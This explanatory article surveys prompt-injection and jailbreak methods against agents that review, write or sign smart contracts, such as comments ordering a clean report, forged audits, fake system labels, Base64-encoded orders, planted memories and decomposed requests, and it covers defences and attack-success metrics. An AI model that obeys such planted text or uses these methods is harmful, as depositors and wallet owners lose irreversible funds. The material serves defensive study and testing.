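# Adversarial prompts that lead language-model agents to approve malicious smart contracts, and how such attacks are tested

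## Smart contracts, reviewing agents and signing agents

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money. A language-model agent is a system built around a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, that reads material and can act on it through other programs. Investigators and investors ask agents whether a contract is safe, programmers use them to write and check contract code, and some agents control a wallet and send payments. An adversarial prompt here is text written to push such an agent towards a wrong verdict or a harmful payment. Blockchain payments are so hard to reverse that a single wrong approval can lose all the money at stake.

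### What a smart contract is

A blockchain is an append-only list of records that a network of computers maintains jointly, without any of them having to trust the others. Bitcoin uses its blockchain to record payments. Ethereum, which launched in 2015, added programs called smart contracts. *Introduction to smart contracts*, in the Ethereum developer documentation, describes a contract as code and data stored at an address on the chain, with its own balance. It compares a contract to a vending machine, an analogy from Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract": the right input guarantees a certain output without a clerk. Users send transactions to the contract, each transaction runs one of its functions, and the code determines where the money goes. Anyone who can write the code and pay the network's fee can deploy a contract without an authority checking it first.

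Mistakes tend to be permanent for two reasons. The network offers no way to cancel a transaction once it has gone through, and a contract's code is fixed after deployment. *Prompt to Pwn* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that fixed code makes contracts hard to patch, so a flaw stays open to attack for as long as the contract holds anything worth taking. A common workaround is to put a "proxy" contract at the public address and have it forward every call to another contract, which the owner can later replace. This allows repairs, but *From Viral to Void* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) points out that it also lets a dishonest team swap in a malicious version after everyone has looked. An agent's review of a proxied contract therefore covers only the code in use at the time of the review.

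Blockchain communities have occasionally undone a theft. In 2016 an attacker drained roughly $60 million of ether, Ethereum's currency, from a crowdfunding contract known as The DAO. The computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer had co-written a public warning about the contract three weeks earlier. In *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, Sirer (2026) recounts how the Ethereum community changed the network's rules to return the money, and how the chain split in two because part of the network kept the unaltered record. More recently, the council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, intervened after a theft. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council briefly rewrote a core contract so that it could send a transaction in the thief's name, moved about 30,766 ether to a frozen address, and then restored the original contract.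 The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) valued the frozen ether at $71.1 million, about a quarter of the $292 million stolen. Someone who loses a few thousand dollars to a malicious contract is unlikely to get this kind of intervention.

### Code, selectors and allowances

Programmers usually write contracts in Solidity. A compiler then turns the source code into bytecode, the low-level instructions that the blockchain runs. Only the bytecode has to be public. Compilation loses information, and according to Sourcify's *What is source code verification?*, nobody can reverse it to recover the original source. Decompilers can produce a readable approximation, but without the author's comments.

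Authors who want their contracts to be trusted therefore publish the source, and a verification service recompiles it and compares the result with the bytecode on the chain. A match earns the contract a "Verified" label. But comments and variable names generally leave no trace in the instructions that run, so a malicious author can add deceptive comments to the source and still get a match, as the Ethereum documentation warns in *Verifying smart contracts*. A stricter check compares the exact source files with a fingerprint of them that the compiler attaches to the bytecode, but Etherscan, the most widely used service, does not perform it. Even the stricter check only establishes that the published text is the text the author compiled, so it does not catch comments that were deceptive from the start.

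Bytecode also lacks most function names. A call to a contract opens with four bytes, the function selector, which tell the contract which function to run. The function's inputs follow. Solidity's *Contract ABI Specification* defines the selector as the first four bytes of a hash (a fixed-length scramble) of the function's name and input types. A function called "baz" that takes a number and a true-or-false value has the selector cdcd77c0. A reader who does not recognise a selector cannot tell from it whether the function updates a score or empties the vault, and has to work that out from the instructions.

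Token allowances matter most for agents that sign. Most tokens on Ethereum follow the *ERC-20* standard (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015), under which an owner can call a function named "approve" to let another address withdraw tokens from the owner's account, repeatedly, up to a stated limit. If Alice approves an exchange for 1,000 tokens, it can take 300 today and 700 next month without asking her again. But if she approves a thief's address for her whole balance, the thief can then take all of it, even though her balance doesn't change when she signs. A later extension, *ERC-2612* (Ethereum Improvement Proposals), lets an owner set an allowance by signing a message, without sending a transaction, so agreeing to sign a message can be as dangerous as agreeing to pay.

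### Vulnerable contracts and malicious ones

The DAO was a vulnerable contract, meaning that its developers made a mistake that an outsider could exploit. It paid out money before it updated the balance, so the attacker could withdraw again and again. A malicious contract takes other people's assets because its developer designed it to.

Security tools mostly look for vulnerable contracts. Programs such as Slither and Mythril search code for known types of flaw, including the late balance update exploited in the attack on The DAO, arithmetic that overflows, and sensitive functions that anyone can call. A malicious contract can have none of these flaws. An example is a vault with correct arithmetic and a function that sends every deposit to the owner, which only the owner can call. A tool that checks whether an outsider could steal the money will correctly find that none could, since the thief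 is the owner. Xiao and colleagues also assume, in their study of exploits, that the attacker is an outsider with no private keys (the secrets that authorise transactions from an account). That assumption is sensible for vulnerable contracts but excludes malicious ones.

Timo Schefold, who works on digital financial investigations for the police of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, makes the related complaint in *The Deception Delta* (2026) that the standard benchmarks for these tools cover conventional flaws but leave out deliberately concealed malice. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a tool, or a language model, would notice a contract designed to steal from its users.

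Schefold counts a privileged party's powers as a drain only if there is an executable path by which that party can extract the deposits. Lesser powers may be a reason for caution, but flagging every contract whose owner has special powers would go too far, because many honest projects let the owner pause trading or replace a faulty component.

Malicious contracts come in three main forms:

- A hidden drain is a function, or a chain of functions, that lets a privileged party take the deposited funds and that the author has disguised as routine administration.
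- A honeypot, in the definition of Torres, Steichen and State (2019), in *The Art of The Scam*, pretends to leak its funds to anyone who first sends it some money, and then traps what they send.
- A rug pull is a scheme in which a project team attracts investors to a token and then abruptly takes the money, leaving the token worthless.

These overlap, and only some rug pulls rely on malicious code. Some teams hide functions in the code that let them create or destroy tokens at will, which *RPHunter* (2025) lists among the code risks of rug pulls. But in the most common version, according to Song and colleagues, the team withdraws its own stake from the pool of funds in which the token trades, using the pool's ordinary withdrawal function. In that case the token's code can be flawless, so even a perfect reviewer would find nothing wrong with it.

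### Three points of approval

The simplest way for a reviewing agent to fail is to give a wrong audit verdict when someone asks whether a contract is safe. The contract's author, who has the most to gain from a wrong answer, supplies almost everything the agent reads, including the code, names, comments, documentation and perhaps an earlier audit report. Song and colleagues list audit reports among the things that scam projects forge. Anyone who deposits money because of the wrong verdict bears the loss. The verdict is only advice and a human usually still decides, but an investor who cannot read code has little to check it against. Schefold's concern is the investigator who uses a model for a first look at a suspicious contract. If the model mistakes a drain built into the contract for an outside attack, the police will look for a hacker who does not exist, when the suspect is the person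 who deployed the contract.

Agents also review proposed code changes before they are merged into a project. Whoever proposes the change, who may be a stranger in an open-source project, supplies the text the agent reads, including the description and discussion as well as the code. If the change is malicious, the loss falls on the project's users, most of whom will never have seen the review. Depending on the team's setup, the agent's approval may be one opinion that a maintainer reads, or it may be enough to merge the change automatically. Mistakes are easiest to undo at this approval point, because the team can easily remove a bad change if it notices before the contract is live and holding other people's money.

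Signing leaves the least room for error. A signing agent gets its task from the wallet's owner, but to carry it out the agent may read web pages, chat messages, token descriptions, the output of other programs and its own stored notes, and outsiders can write to many of these. If an attack succeeds, the owner bears the loss, often within seconds. A human reviews the transaction before the agent signs only if someone has built that step in. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, gives agents a way to request human approval for sensitive operations. Owners can also keep their funds in a "multisig" contract, which pays out only when, say, four of seven key-holders sign.

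Neither arrangement helps much if the people signing cannot tell what they are approving. Raw transaction data is nearly unreadable, which leads to what the Ethereum site's plain-language guide, also titled *Introduction to smart contracts*, calls "blind signing", where users approve a transaction without understanding what it will do. Wallet developers are moving to a standard that translates the data into ordinary sentences. In the meantime, a confirmation button adds less safety than it appears to. Requiring several signatures does not guarantee safety either. In February 2025, attackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, whose funds were held in a multisig wallet.

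### How text can mislead an agent

In a prompt injection attack, someone inserts adversarial instructions into text that a model reads. In direct prompt injection, the person talking to the agent types the instructions. For example, a stranger might try to persuade a public chatbot with a wallet to pay them. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in material that the agent will read while doing its task. For example, an attacker might write a comment in a contract asking the reviewing agent to report no problems. The user who requested the review may never see the comment.

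A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was safety-trained to refuse, such as writing code to steal from a particular contract. The main difference from an indirect injection is that the user wants the output of a jailbreak but is usually the victim of an injection. The same text can be both. An attacker can also mislead a reviewer without any instructions, by giving a function that drains funds a harmless-sounding name.

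Injection works because language models have no fixed boundary between instructions and input. The developer's standing instructions, the user's question and the contract under review all reach the model as one long sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model produces its answer by predicting what should come next. Special tokens mark where one part ends and another begins, but the model has only learned from training to give those marks weight. No separate mechanism prevents text in the contract from acting as an instruction. The contract call described above does have a fixed boundary, since the first four bytes select the function and everything after them is input. The contract may still handle that input badly, but the input cannot change which function was selected.

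Schefold cites two defences that developers can use. One trains models to put privileged instructions ahead of untrusted content. The other, a system called StruQ, feeds instructions and data to the model separately. Both made models materially harder to fool, but they only make the right behaviour more likely and don't guarantee it.

Another option is to delete the suspect text before the model sees it. Xiao and colleagues strip out comments in their exploit experiments, partly to avoid misleading the models. This has limited value for a reviewer, because function names and text strings inside the program can also mislead, and comments are often the only record of what the author claims the code is for. An honest review has to compare that claim with what the code does.

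### The attacker

The attacker in these attacks is an outsider who controls some of the text or code that the agent reads. They may write the contract, propose the code change, post the web page or talk to the agent directly. They cannot alter the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and they do not hold the victim's private key, so they need the agent to sign for them. In their survey, Ferrag and colleagues classify this as input manipulation, separate from attacks that compromise the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor in its parameters.

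An attacker who is an outsider to the agent can still own the contract, and usually does when the contract hides a drain. Schefold assumes an attacker who knows that investors or protocols use language models for review and who designs the contract to get past them. That assumption seems right, because many of the models are sold to the public and an attacker can test a contract on one of them as often as they like before any victim sees it.

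## The kinds of adversarial prompt

Adversarial prompts differ in where the text reaches the agent and in what effect it has. The two are mostly independent. A forged audit summary misleads an agent in much the same way whether the attacker puts it in a code comment, on a website or in the agent's stored notes. *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026), which plants misleading material in hacking exercises for security agents, also labels the failure a trap is meant to cause separately from where the trap is placed. The place of entry mostly determines who can mount the attack and which filters it has to pass, while the effect determines what kind of check would defeat it.

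### An invented staking vault

Suppose a staking vault pays rewards on deposits of a token and lets depositors withdraw what they put in. Its "rebalance" function, which only the owner can call, sends every token in the vault to an address the owner picks. Schefold's plainest test contract is a similar staking vault, with a drain function whose name describes what it does.

A reviewer can catch this drain by listing every way tokens can leave the vault and checking who can trigger each one, where the tokens go and how much can leave at once. The list should include direct transfers, allowances that the vault grants to other addresses, calls to outside contracts, and any means of replacing the code. An ordinary withdrawal returns a depositor's own balance, but `rebalance` sends everyone's balance to any address the owner chooses. This "outflow check" doesn't use the contract author's comments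 or documents. If a conventional program compiles the list instead of the language model, persuasive text can have very little effect on the check.

### Where the text enters

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, define an agent's context as c = (p, d, k, h), where p is the user's prompt, d is external data such as web pages and blockchain records, k is fixed background knowledge and h is the history of past interactions. In a context manipulation attack, someone adds a limited amount of malicious material to one or more of these parts, which turns c into c\*. The attack works to the extent that P(a\* | c\*) is high, where a\* is a sequence of actions that the attacker wants and that was not legitimate in the original context. Adding material to p is a direct prompt injection, adding it to d is an indirect one, and adding it to h is a memory injection.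 Patlan and colleagues count a text response as an action, so the definition covers a false verdict of "safe" as well as a stolen payment.

For contract review it helps to divide external data further, because different people can write to different parts of it.

| Entry point | Who can write there | In the vault example |
|---|---|---|
| User message | Whoever is talking to the agent | The vault's author poses as an investor and asks for a clean report to post publicly |
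| Contract code and strings | The contract's author | Text placed beside rebalance |
| Retrieved page or post | Anyone who can publish | A project website with a forged audit |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose messages the agent saves, or an intruder in its database | A note that the vault passed an earlier review |
| Tool description | Whoever publishes the tool | A contract scanner whose description includes an order to skip owner-only functions |

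Most of these places are supposed to have no authority over the agent. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises how model vendors rank the channels. The user's message has medium authority, while retrieved pages, tool outputs, automatically saved memories and uploaded files have none. Text quoted inside the user's message also has none, so a contract pasted into the chat should not gain the user's authority. Tool descriptions rank high if the agent's developer writes them, but at the bottom if they arrive through the Model Context Protocol. The ranking only describes how vendors want models to behave.

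An attack can also come through a source the user trusts. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that used a "skill", a file of instructions that a user installs to teach an agent a task. The attacker took a legitimate skill on security practices and added an instruction, in invisible characters, telling the model Claude to run a command. The user had approved the skill but could not see the addition.

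### Commands that claim authority

In the simplest attack, the author of a malicious contract puts text in its source code telling any model that reviews it to report no problems. This can work because models have no fixed boundary between instructions and input. Models are unlikely to follow an instruction just because an unknown person wrote it, so attackers often claim some authority for it.

Damianakis and Psounis distinguish faked format from claims made in prose. An attacker fakes format by making text look like part of the system, for example with a label that imitates the developer's instructions or with a counterfeit tool result. In prose, the attacker writes as the user, the user's boss or a respected foundation. Developers can counter faked format by marking off untrusted text so that nothing inside it can pass for the system's own markup. This does not stop false claims in prose,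 which developers can counter by verifying the person's authority outside the prompt.

In the vault contract, either version would try to convince the reviewer that someone with authority has already made the decision and that the reviewer only has to report it. The outflow check can't refute an order, which is neither true nor false, but it makes the order irrelevant by showing that rebalance lets the owner take every deposit, no matter who wrote the comment.

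### False evidence of safety

Other attacks contain no instructions. Golinelli and colleagues use the term "adversarial task contamination" for misleading material in an agent's surroundings, whether or not it includes instructions. One of their examples is a forged log entry that marks a security problem as already fixed. An agent that trusts the entry may stop investigating.

Schefold built two contracts around false evidence. One carries metadata with a field for whether the owner can drain the funds, set to "false". The other contains about 4.1 kilobytes of invented audit documentation, including a fake attestation from a reputable firm and a technical explanation of the drain. The explanation presents the drain as half of a harmless accounting cycle, in which the contract empties a balance and then refills it. This explanation seems to me the more dangerous part, because it still works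 on a reviewer that finds the drain. The reviewer can describe the mechanism correctly, match it to the explanation and report it as normal, a failure Schefold calls rationalization.

False evidence about the vault would have the reviewer believe that the owner can't take deposits, or that the taking is harmless. These are claims that a reviewer can test:

- The outflow check directly contradicts metadata on which the owner has no access to deposits.
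- If a document describes a refill, there should be code that puts the tokens back, and the owner should have no way to skip it.
- An audit report is only relevant if the named firm really issued it and the audited code matches the code on the chain.
- A list of passing tests proves little unless one of the tests calls rebalance as the owner, with other people's deposits in the vault.

Attackers can also plant several false sources at once. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) tested this by replacing one, three or five of every ten passages that an agent retrieved with false ones, in styles ranging from formal and full of citations to hedged rumour. Similarly, a search for the vault might return five approving posts, all by the vault's author, and an agent that counts them as independent opinions would be misled before it reads the code.

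### Redirection, encoding and dilution

Conversational social engineering tries to get the model to review a different contract. One of Schefold's contracts contains text that reads like an embarrassed message from the user about having pasted the wrong bytecode. Next to it is the complete bytecode of a harmless token. This exploits the model's helpfulness, since people do paste the wrong thing and a good assistant adapts. With the vault, the reviewer would believe it was meant to review another contract, and could then give an accurate verdict on the wrong code. To refute the message, the reviewer has to check whether any path through the program runs the embedded code. In Schefold's contract none does, so the embedded code is only stored data. The reviewer should also confirm that the code it analysed is the code at the address the user asked about.

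An attacker can hide an order from filters by encoding it, for example in Base64 (a common way of representing data as letters and digits), another language or invisible characters. According to Damianakis and Psounis, this works because many detectors only classify plain English, while the model behind them can often read the encoded text as well. Chang and colleagues distinguish between whether text is visible and whether people can read it. Few people can read a Base64 string, even when a web page displays it. A browser doesn't display an English sentence in the page's hidden comments, but a reviewer who opens the page's source can find and read it.

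Encoded instructions are more dangerous when one model decodes text for another. Suppose a helper model summarizes the vault's strings in plain English, and a second model gives its verdict based on the summary. The order to give a clean report now reaches the second model in clear language from a component it has reason to trust, so it would treat the order as a legitimate request. An attacker used this kind of route to reach the wallet agent Bankr through the chatbot Grok. Developers should trust decoded text only as much as its source, which here is the contract under review. Encoding alone doesn't show that a contract is malicious, because honest contracts also store encoded data, such as images, but the reviewer can check what the code does with the string.

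Dilution hides the drain among harmless material. Schefold's largest contract surrounds its drains with more than 30 working functions for tasks such as governance and delegation. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) does the same with messages, padding them until the attack typically makes up 2 to 20 per cent of the text. Unlike a forged audit, the padding need not contain anything false. A reviewer would mistake a padded vault for an elaborate but ordinary governance system, and its rebalance function for routine housekeeping. The outflow check holds up well, because functions that move no money add nothing to its list.

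### Planted memories

Some agents save notes on past conversations and consult them before later tasks. Patlan and colleagues show two ways to corrupt these notes. An attacker with access to the storage can edit them directly. An attacker without access can hide malicious instructions in an ordinary message, which the agent then saves in full as part of its history, even if it responds only to the harmless part.

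For the vault, a planted note might record that the user examined the contract last month and accepted the owner's powers. The agent would treat the note as its own earlier work. An outflow check on the current code overrides the note, and the agent should run one even without signs of tampering, because the owner of a proxied contract may have replaced the code since then.

Memory attacks outlast the message that started them. Chang and colleagues point out that once an agent stores a malicious rule, deleting the original text may have no effect, and the agent can later treat the rule as trusted guidance even though it came from an untrusted source. When Patlan and colleagues tagged external text as untrusted data, the tags stopped a simple injection through a social-media reply but not a memory attack. A developer therefore has to control what the agent writes to memory as well as what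 it reads.

### Camouflage without persuasive text

An author can also hide a drain using code alone. In one of Schefold's contracts, the extraction runs through a chain of five internal functions, none of which reveals it. In another, the contract reads both the recipient and the function to call from its own storage when it runs. A reviewer of such a vault would believe it had no drain. The outflow check still works in principle, but it requires following values through several steps, and the reviewer may need to read the contract's current storage, which is not in the bytecode. It is more reliable to call the owner's functions on a private copy of the chain and see whether the deposits disappear. Schefold confirmed the drains in six of the test contracts this way.

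Structural camouflage is a borderline case. Damianakis and Psounis only count injected text that overrides a trusted instruction, so their taxonomy leaves it out. Schefold includes it under "adversarial deception", which covers any working mechanism that moves funds to a privileged party, with two conditions. The contract's author must have concealed the mechanism through choices aimed at the analyst's reasoning, and the contract must be able to survive a reasonable surface review. That is a sensible scope for testing reviewers, since depositors lose the same money whether the reviewer was misled by injected text or by the code's structure. But a model that misses a drain spread over five steps has failed to understand the code, and better resistance to injection won't fix that.

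### Attacks on models that write contracts

If the agent writes contracts instead of reviewing them, the attacker may be the user. Someone who wants a vault with a hidden drain can claim to be an authorised security tester, or present the request as part of a story or simulation. Damianakis and Psounis classify these tactics separately, because a claim of authorisation gives the model a real-world reason to comply, while role-play changes the situation in which the model judges the request.

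Azarafrooz cites an espionage campaign, labelled GTG-1002, that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers convinced an agent that it was doing authorised security testing, and it then carried out roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the intrusion. Checking the code could not verify such a claim about the vault, because a tester and a thief can drain it in exactly the same way. Proof of authorisation has to come from outside the conversation, for example from the client who supposedly commissioned the test.

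According to Azarafrooz, the campaign got past safety checks mainly by decomposition, which splits the work into steps that are each harmless on their own. In the vault, one request might concern a function that changes a payout address and another a function that moves idle funds. Both functions have honest uses, so each request would look like routine maintenance to the model. Only an outflow check on the assembled contract shows that the owner can choose the address and then send everything to it. If the user assembles the pieces elsewhere, the assistant never sees the full contract.

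In a third kind of attack, the victim is the developer who uses the coding assistant. An attacker plants material in files or web pages that the assistant reads, so that it writes insecure code. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) cites a proposal by Oh and colleagues for doing this with malicious instructions. Instructions may not be needed, since models tend to imitate the code around them, and a model working in a project full of owner functions without limits may add another. The developer would correctly believe that the new vault follows the project's conventions, so the outflow check should also cover code that an honest user asked for.

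### Following an instruction and believing a claim

An agent that obeys a comment in the vault's code is following instructions from someone with no authority to give them. If it accepts the forged audit instead, it has done its task of evaluating the author's material, but done it badly.

Defences against the first mistake work by separating instructions from data, training models to rank instructions by source, or limiting the actions that untrusted text can trigger. The easiest to add is a guard instruction, which tells the reviewer to ignore any instructions in the material. These defences do little against a forged audit, because the audit contains no instructions.

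Limits on actions work especially poorly for reviewing agents. Chang and colleagues describe an injection that makes an agent report a $500 invoice as $50. The agent still produces the summary the user requested, so a defence that only blocks unrequested actions doesn't stop the attack. An injection that causes a false verdict on the vault works the same way. Limits help signing agents more because they can stop a payment that nobody requested, but an expected payment can still go to the wrong account.

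An agent can refute a false claim with direct evidence. Golinelli and colleagues note that an agent can always reject the false cues in their exercises by testing them, but that it is an open question whether agents do so reliably and within their budget. Schefold suggests that a model with the source code can check comments against the visible logic, whereas a model with only bytecode relies on the embedded text to work out what the program means. Testing claims doesn't help against an order to send one ether to a given address, which contains no claim to test, so a signing agent also needs the other defences.

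Many attacks combine the two. One of Schefold's contracts contains a string that begins like a system message and includes a claim that the Ethereum Foundation has verified the contract. Even if the reviewer gives the fake label no authority, it must still check the false claim. Damianakis and Psounis found that the typical attack template in curated public collections combines two of their six classes. In a competition where people attacked a defended email assistant, 76 per cent of a sample of templates used faked format, compared with 35 per cent in the collections, and 69 per cent disguised their wording, compared with 5 per cent. This evidence comes from a single competition about email, but it suggests that tests built from plain orders will miss much of what a determined attacker would try.

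### Where the taxonomies disagree

Damianakis and Psounis compared their six classes with the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier schemes. Of those categories, 779 matched at least one class, and the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal or the delivery channel. Much of the disagreement between schemes is therefore about what to sort by. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts attacks by whether the attacker wrote the text using rules of thumb or generated it with an optimisation method. This distinction affects how much effort an attack takes to produce, but it gives someone reviewing the vault little help in deciding what to check.

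Even schemes that sort attacks by mechanism classify the same attack differently. *AttackEval* (2026) treats giving the model a new persona as a "syntactic" attack, meaning one on the surface form of the text. Damianakis and Psounis put it under scenario framing, which seems right, because rewording the prompt doesn't remove the persona.

Planted memories are harder to classify. Ferrag and colleagues classify them as compromise of the model, along with backdoors in its parameters, but put the poisoning of retrieved documents under system and privacy attacks. Patlan and colleagues treat both as manipulation of the context. Their grouping fits this setting better, since an outsider can plant a memory without changing the model's weights and the owner can delete it without retraining the model. Damianakis and Psounis regard memory as just another channel for familiar kinds of text. This describes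 the text fairly but leaves out its persistence, which is why memory needs its own controls.

Researchers disagree most deeply about whether the text alone is enough to classify an adversarial prompt. Damianakis and Psounis classify prompts by their wording and set aside delivery and goal. Chang and colleagues argue that the same sentence can be an attack or a legitimate request, depending on the user's task and the system's rules. For example, a note in the vault's documentation might put rebalance outside the scope of the review. If the client who commissioned the review set that scope, the reviewer should respect it and state the exclusion in the report. If the vault's author added the note to mislead an investor's agent, it is an injection. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 disclosed incidents and concede that many relied on delivery rather than wording.

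## How attack success is measured

Researchers usually measure an adversarial prompt's effectiveness by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker succeeds. They calculate this rate in different ways, and the method can affect the result as much as the attack does. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a comparison in which one jailbreak scored 89 per cent and another 31 per cent. The testers had generated 392 responses to each harmful request for the higher-scoring jailbreak and judged the most promising one, but had generated only one response per request for the other.

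### Building a test

A tester starts with cases for which they already know the correct answers, called the ground truth. For an agent that reviews contracts, these cases would be contracts with and without code that drains funds. The tester can confirm each answer by running the contract on a private chain.

Labels from published audits are less reliable. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark of about 120 contract flaws, mostly from public audit competitions. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of the benchmark and concluded that at least four flaws labelled "high severity" can't be exploited. In one of these, a trader could supposedly cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds. According to OpenZeppelin, the contract rejects the second cancellation because the first erases the order's owner. A reviewer that correctly dismissed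 this flaw would lose marks.

The tester then needs a clean baseline, meaning the same system's results on the same cases without the attack, and harmless controls that closely resemble the malicious contracts. Schefold built a harmless vault with the same owner-only function and chain of internal calls as the vault with the forged audit, but its calls update balances instead of sending tokens out. A reviewer that flags both vaults is probably reacting to their general appearance. Putting the adversarial text into a harmless contract also helps, because a reviewer may flag strange text without having found a drain.

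The tester should choose the scoring rule before running the attack and run each case several times, because a model's answers vary. Schefold ran every combination of model, contract and prompt five times.

Tests of agents that act also need to include ordinary tasks, because an agent that refuses everything blocks every attack but is useless. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes harmless tasks for this reason, and tests direct and indirect attacks separately.

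### Five rates and a worked example

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| ASR per attempt | successful attempts ÷ all attempts |
| ASR within k attempts | cases with at least one success in k attempts ÷ all attacked cases |
| ASR among cases the system first got right | cases right when clean but wrong under attack ÷ cases right when clean |
| False alarm rate | harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases |
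| Task success under attack | attacked tasks completed as the user wanted, without the attacker's goal ÷ all attacked tasks |

Suppose a reviewer flags 40 of 50 malicious contracts. A tester then adds a forged audit to all 50. The reviewer now flags only 28 of the same 40 and still misses the other ten. Its miss rate under attack is 22/50, or 44 per cent, but that includes the ten contracts it missed without any attack. The attack changed 12 of the 40 correct verdicts, so the attack success rate (ASR) among those cases is 12/40, or 30 per cent.

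The 44 per cent is the relevant figure for a depositor, who loses the money whatever caused the miss. A developer deciding whether to filter out audit text needs the 30 per cent, because the filter won't help with the ten contracts that the reviewer couldn't interpret in the first place.

The 30 per cent may still overstate the attack's effect. If the reviewer misses four of the same 40 contracts in a second run without the forged audit, random variation could explain about four of the 12 changed verdicts. An attack can also backfire by making the reviewer suspicious of contracts it previously missed. If the forged audit had done this for three contracts, the miss rate would be 19/50, or 38 per cent, while the ASR among the 40 originally caught would still be 30 per cent. A tester should therefore report changes in both directions.

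### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 5 per cent chance per attempt and 20 attempts, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. The same agent could therefore have a reported attack success rate of 5 per cent when measured per attempt or 64 per cent when measured over 20 attempts.

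Some contracts are much easier to attack than others, so real attempts are not independent. If an attack always succeeds on one contract in 20 and never on the other 19, the ASR is 5 per cent both per attempt and within 20 attempts, because repeating the attack never changes the result. If the odds differ less sharply between contracts, the ASR within 20 attempts lies between 5 per cent and the 64 per cent expected from independent attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure could exceed 64 per cent, because later attempts would have better odds than earlier ones.

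*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports results far from what the formula predicts. The experiments used indirect prompt injection to try to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks, such as running a harmful script or sending out the user's files. The average success rate was 57 per cent on one attempt and 80 per cent within 25. If all the attempts had been independent with the same odds, the second figure would have been almost exactly 100 per cent. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, partly because the tasks differ greatly in the harm they cause. Stealing files had a low success rate, but it would hurt the user far more than sending a harmless email to a stranger.

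Repetition can also make a sophisticated attack look better than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. At least one answer counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88 per cent on the same model with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the jailbreak's success came from repetition. A fair test of a forged audit would submit the malicious contract as many times without the audit as with it.

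The number of attempts to measure over depends on the setting. Strangers can message a public chatbot that controls a wallet as often as they like, so the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds matters most. When an investor asks for only one review, the success rate per attempt may be the right measure, unless the contract's author tested several versions on the same model beforehand. An author who tests 20 versions and deploys the one that works best can get the benefit of all 20 attempts in that single review.

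### Ways to score an answer

| Method | What counts as success | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Execution on a simulated chain | Money moves to the attacker | The simulation leaves out something that matters on the real chain |
| Exact match | The answer contains, or lacks, an expected word or label | Correct answers in other words count as wrong |
| Risk rating | The reviewer's rating is below a threshold | Vague caution earns the same credit as finding the drain |
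| Human labels | A person reads the answer and decides | Labelling is slow, and people apply different standards |
| LLM judge | Another language model reads the answer and decides | The judge's errors change with the attack and the model under test |

Executing an agent's transactions is the clearest way to test its actions. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) copied the state of a blockchain from just before each of a series of real thefts. They counted an exploit as successful only if replaying the agent's transactions left the attacker with a net profit. Chen and colleagues similarly check whether an unauthorised payment went through. But EVMbench replays transactions one after another on a fresh local chain, which rules out attacks that depend on precise timing. OpenAI also had to search for ways an agent might cheat the grader. Execution can't score a written verdict,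 but it can establish whether the verdict was true.

Exact match works for a forced choice between "safe" and "unsafe", but it works poorly for longer reports. A keyword search would credit a reviewer with detecting a drain even if the reviewer called it routine accounting, because that report would use much the same words as a warning.

Researchers usually check other methods against human labels, but those labels depend on what the labellers are told to look for. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares four LLM judges with 6,642 human labels, labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply with a harmful request, even when its malicious code would not run. This rule is reasonable for studying whether a model refuses, but it would overstate the danger of a model that writes broken exploits.

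On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, the four LLM judges did only slightly better than chance. The set left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already classified as harmful. LLM judges may therefore be more accurate across all answers, but the answers classified as harmful are the ones that determine a reported attack success rate (ASR).

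Judge errors inflate success rates more when an attack makes many attempts. Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, gives the judge up to that many chances to mistake a harmless answer for a success. In one comparison, it appeared to be the strongest attack but ranked weakest after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that humans confirmed. This correction doesn't account for real successes that the judge missed. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

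Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the bias. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels correctly and FPR is the share of failures that it labels as successes. Suppose an attack works 2 per cent of the time, and the judge correctly labels 90 per cent of successes but mislabels 10 per cent of failures. The reported ASR would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 98, or 11.6 per cent, and most of the reported successes would be false.

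A comparison between two systems can be unfair even if the judge is equally accurate on both. In another example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true ASR of 50 per cent and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on each, but the reported ASRs are 46 and 60 per cent because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. A tester therefore needs human labels for each combination of system and attack, and can't rely on one overall accuracy figure.

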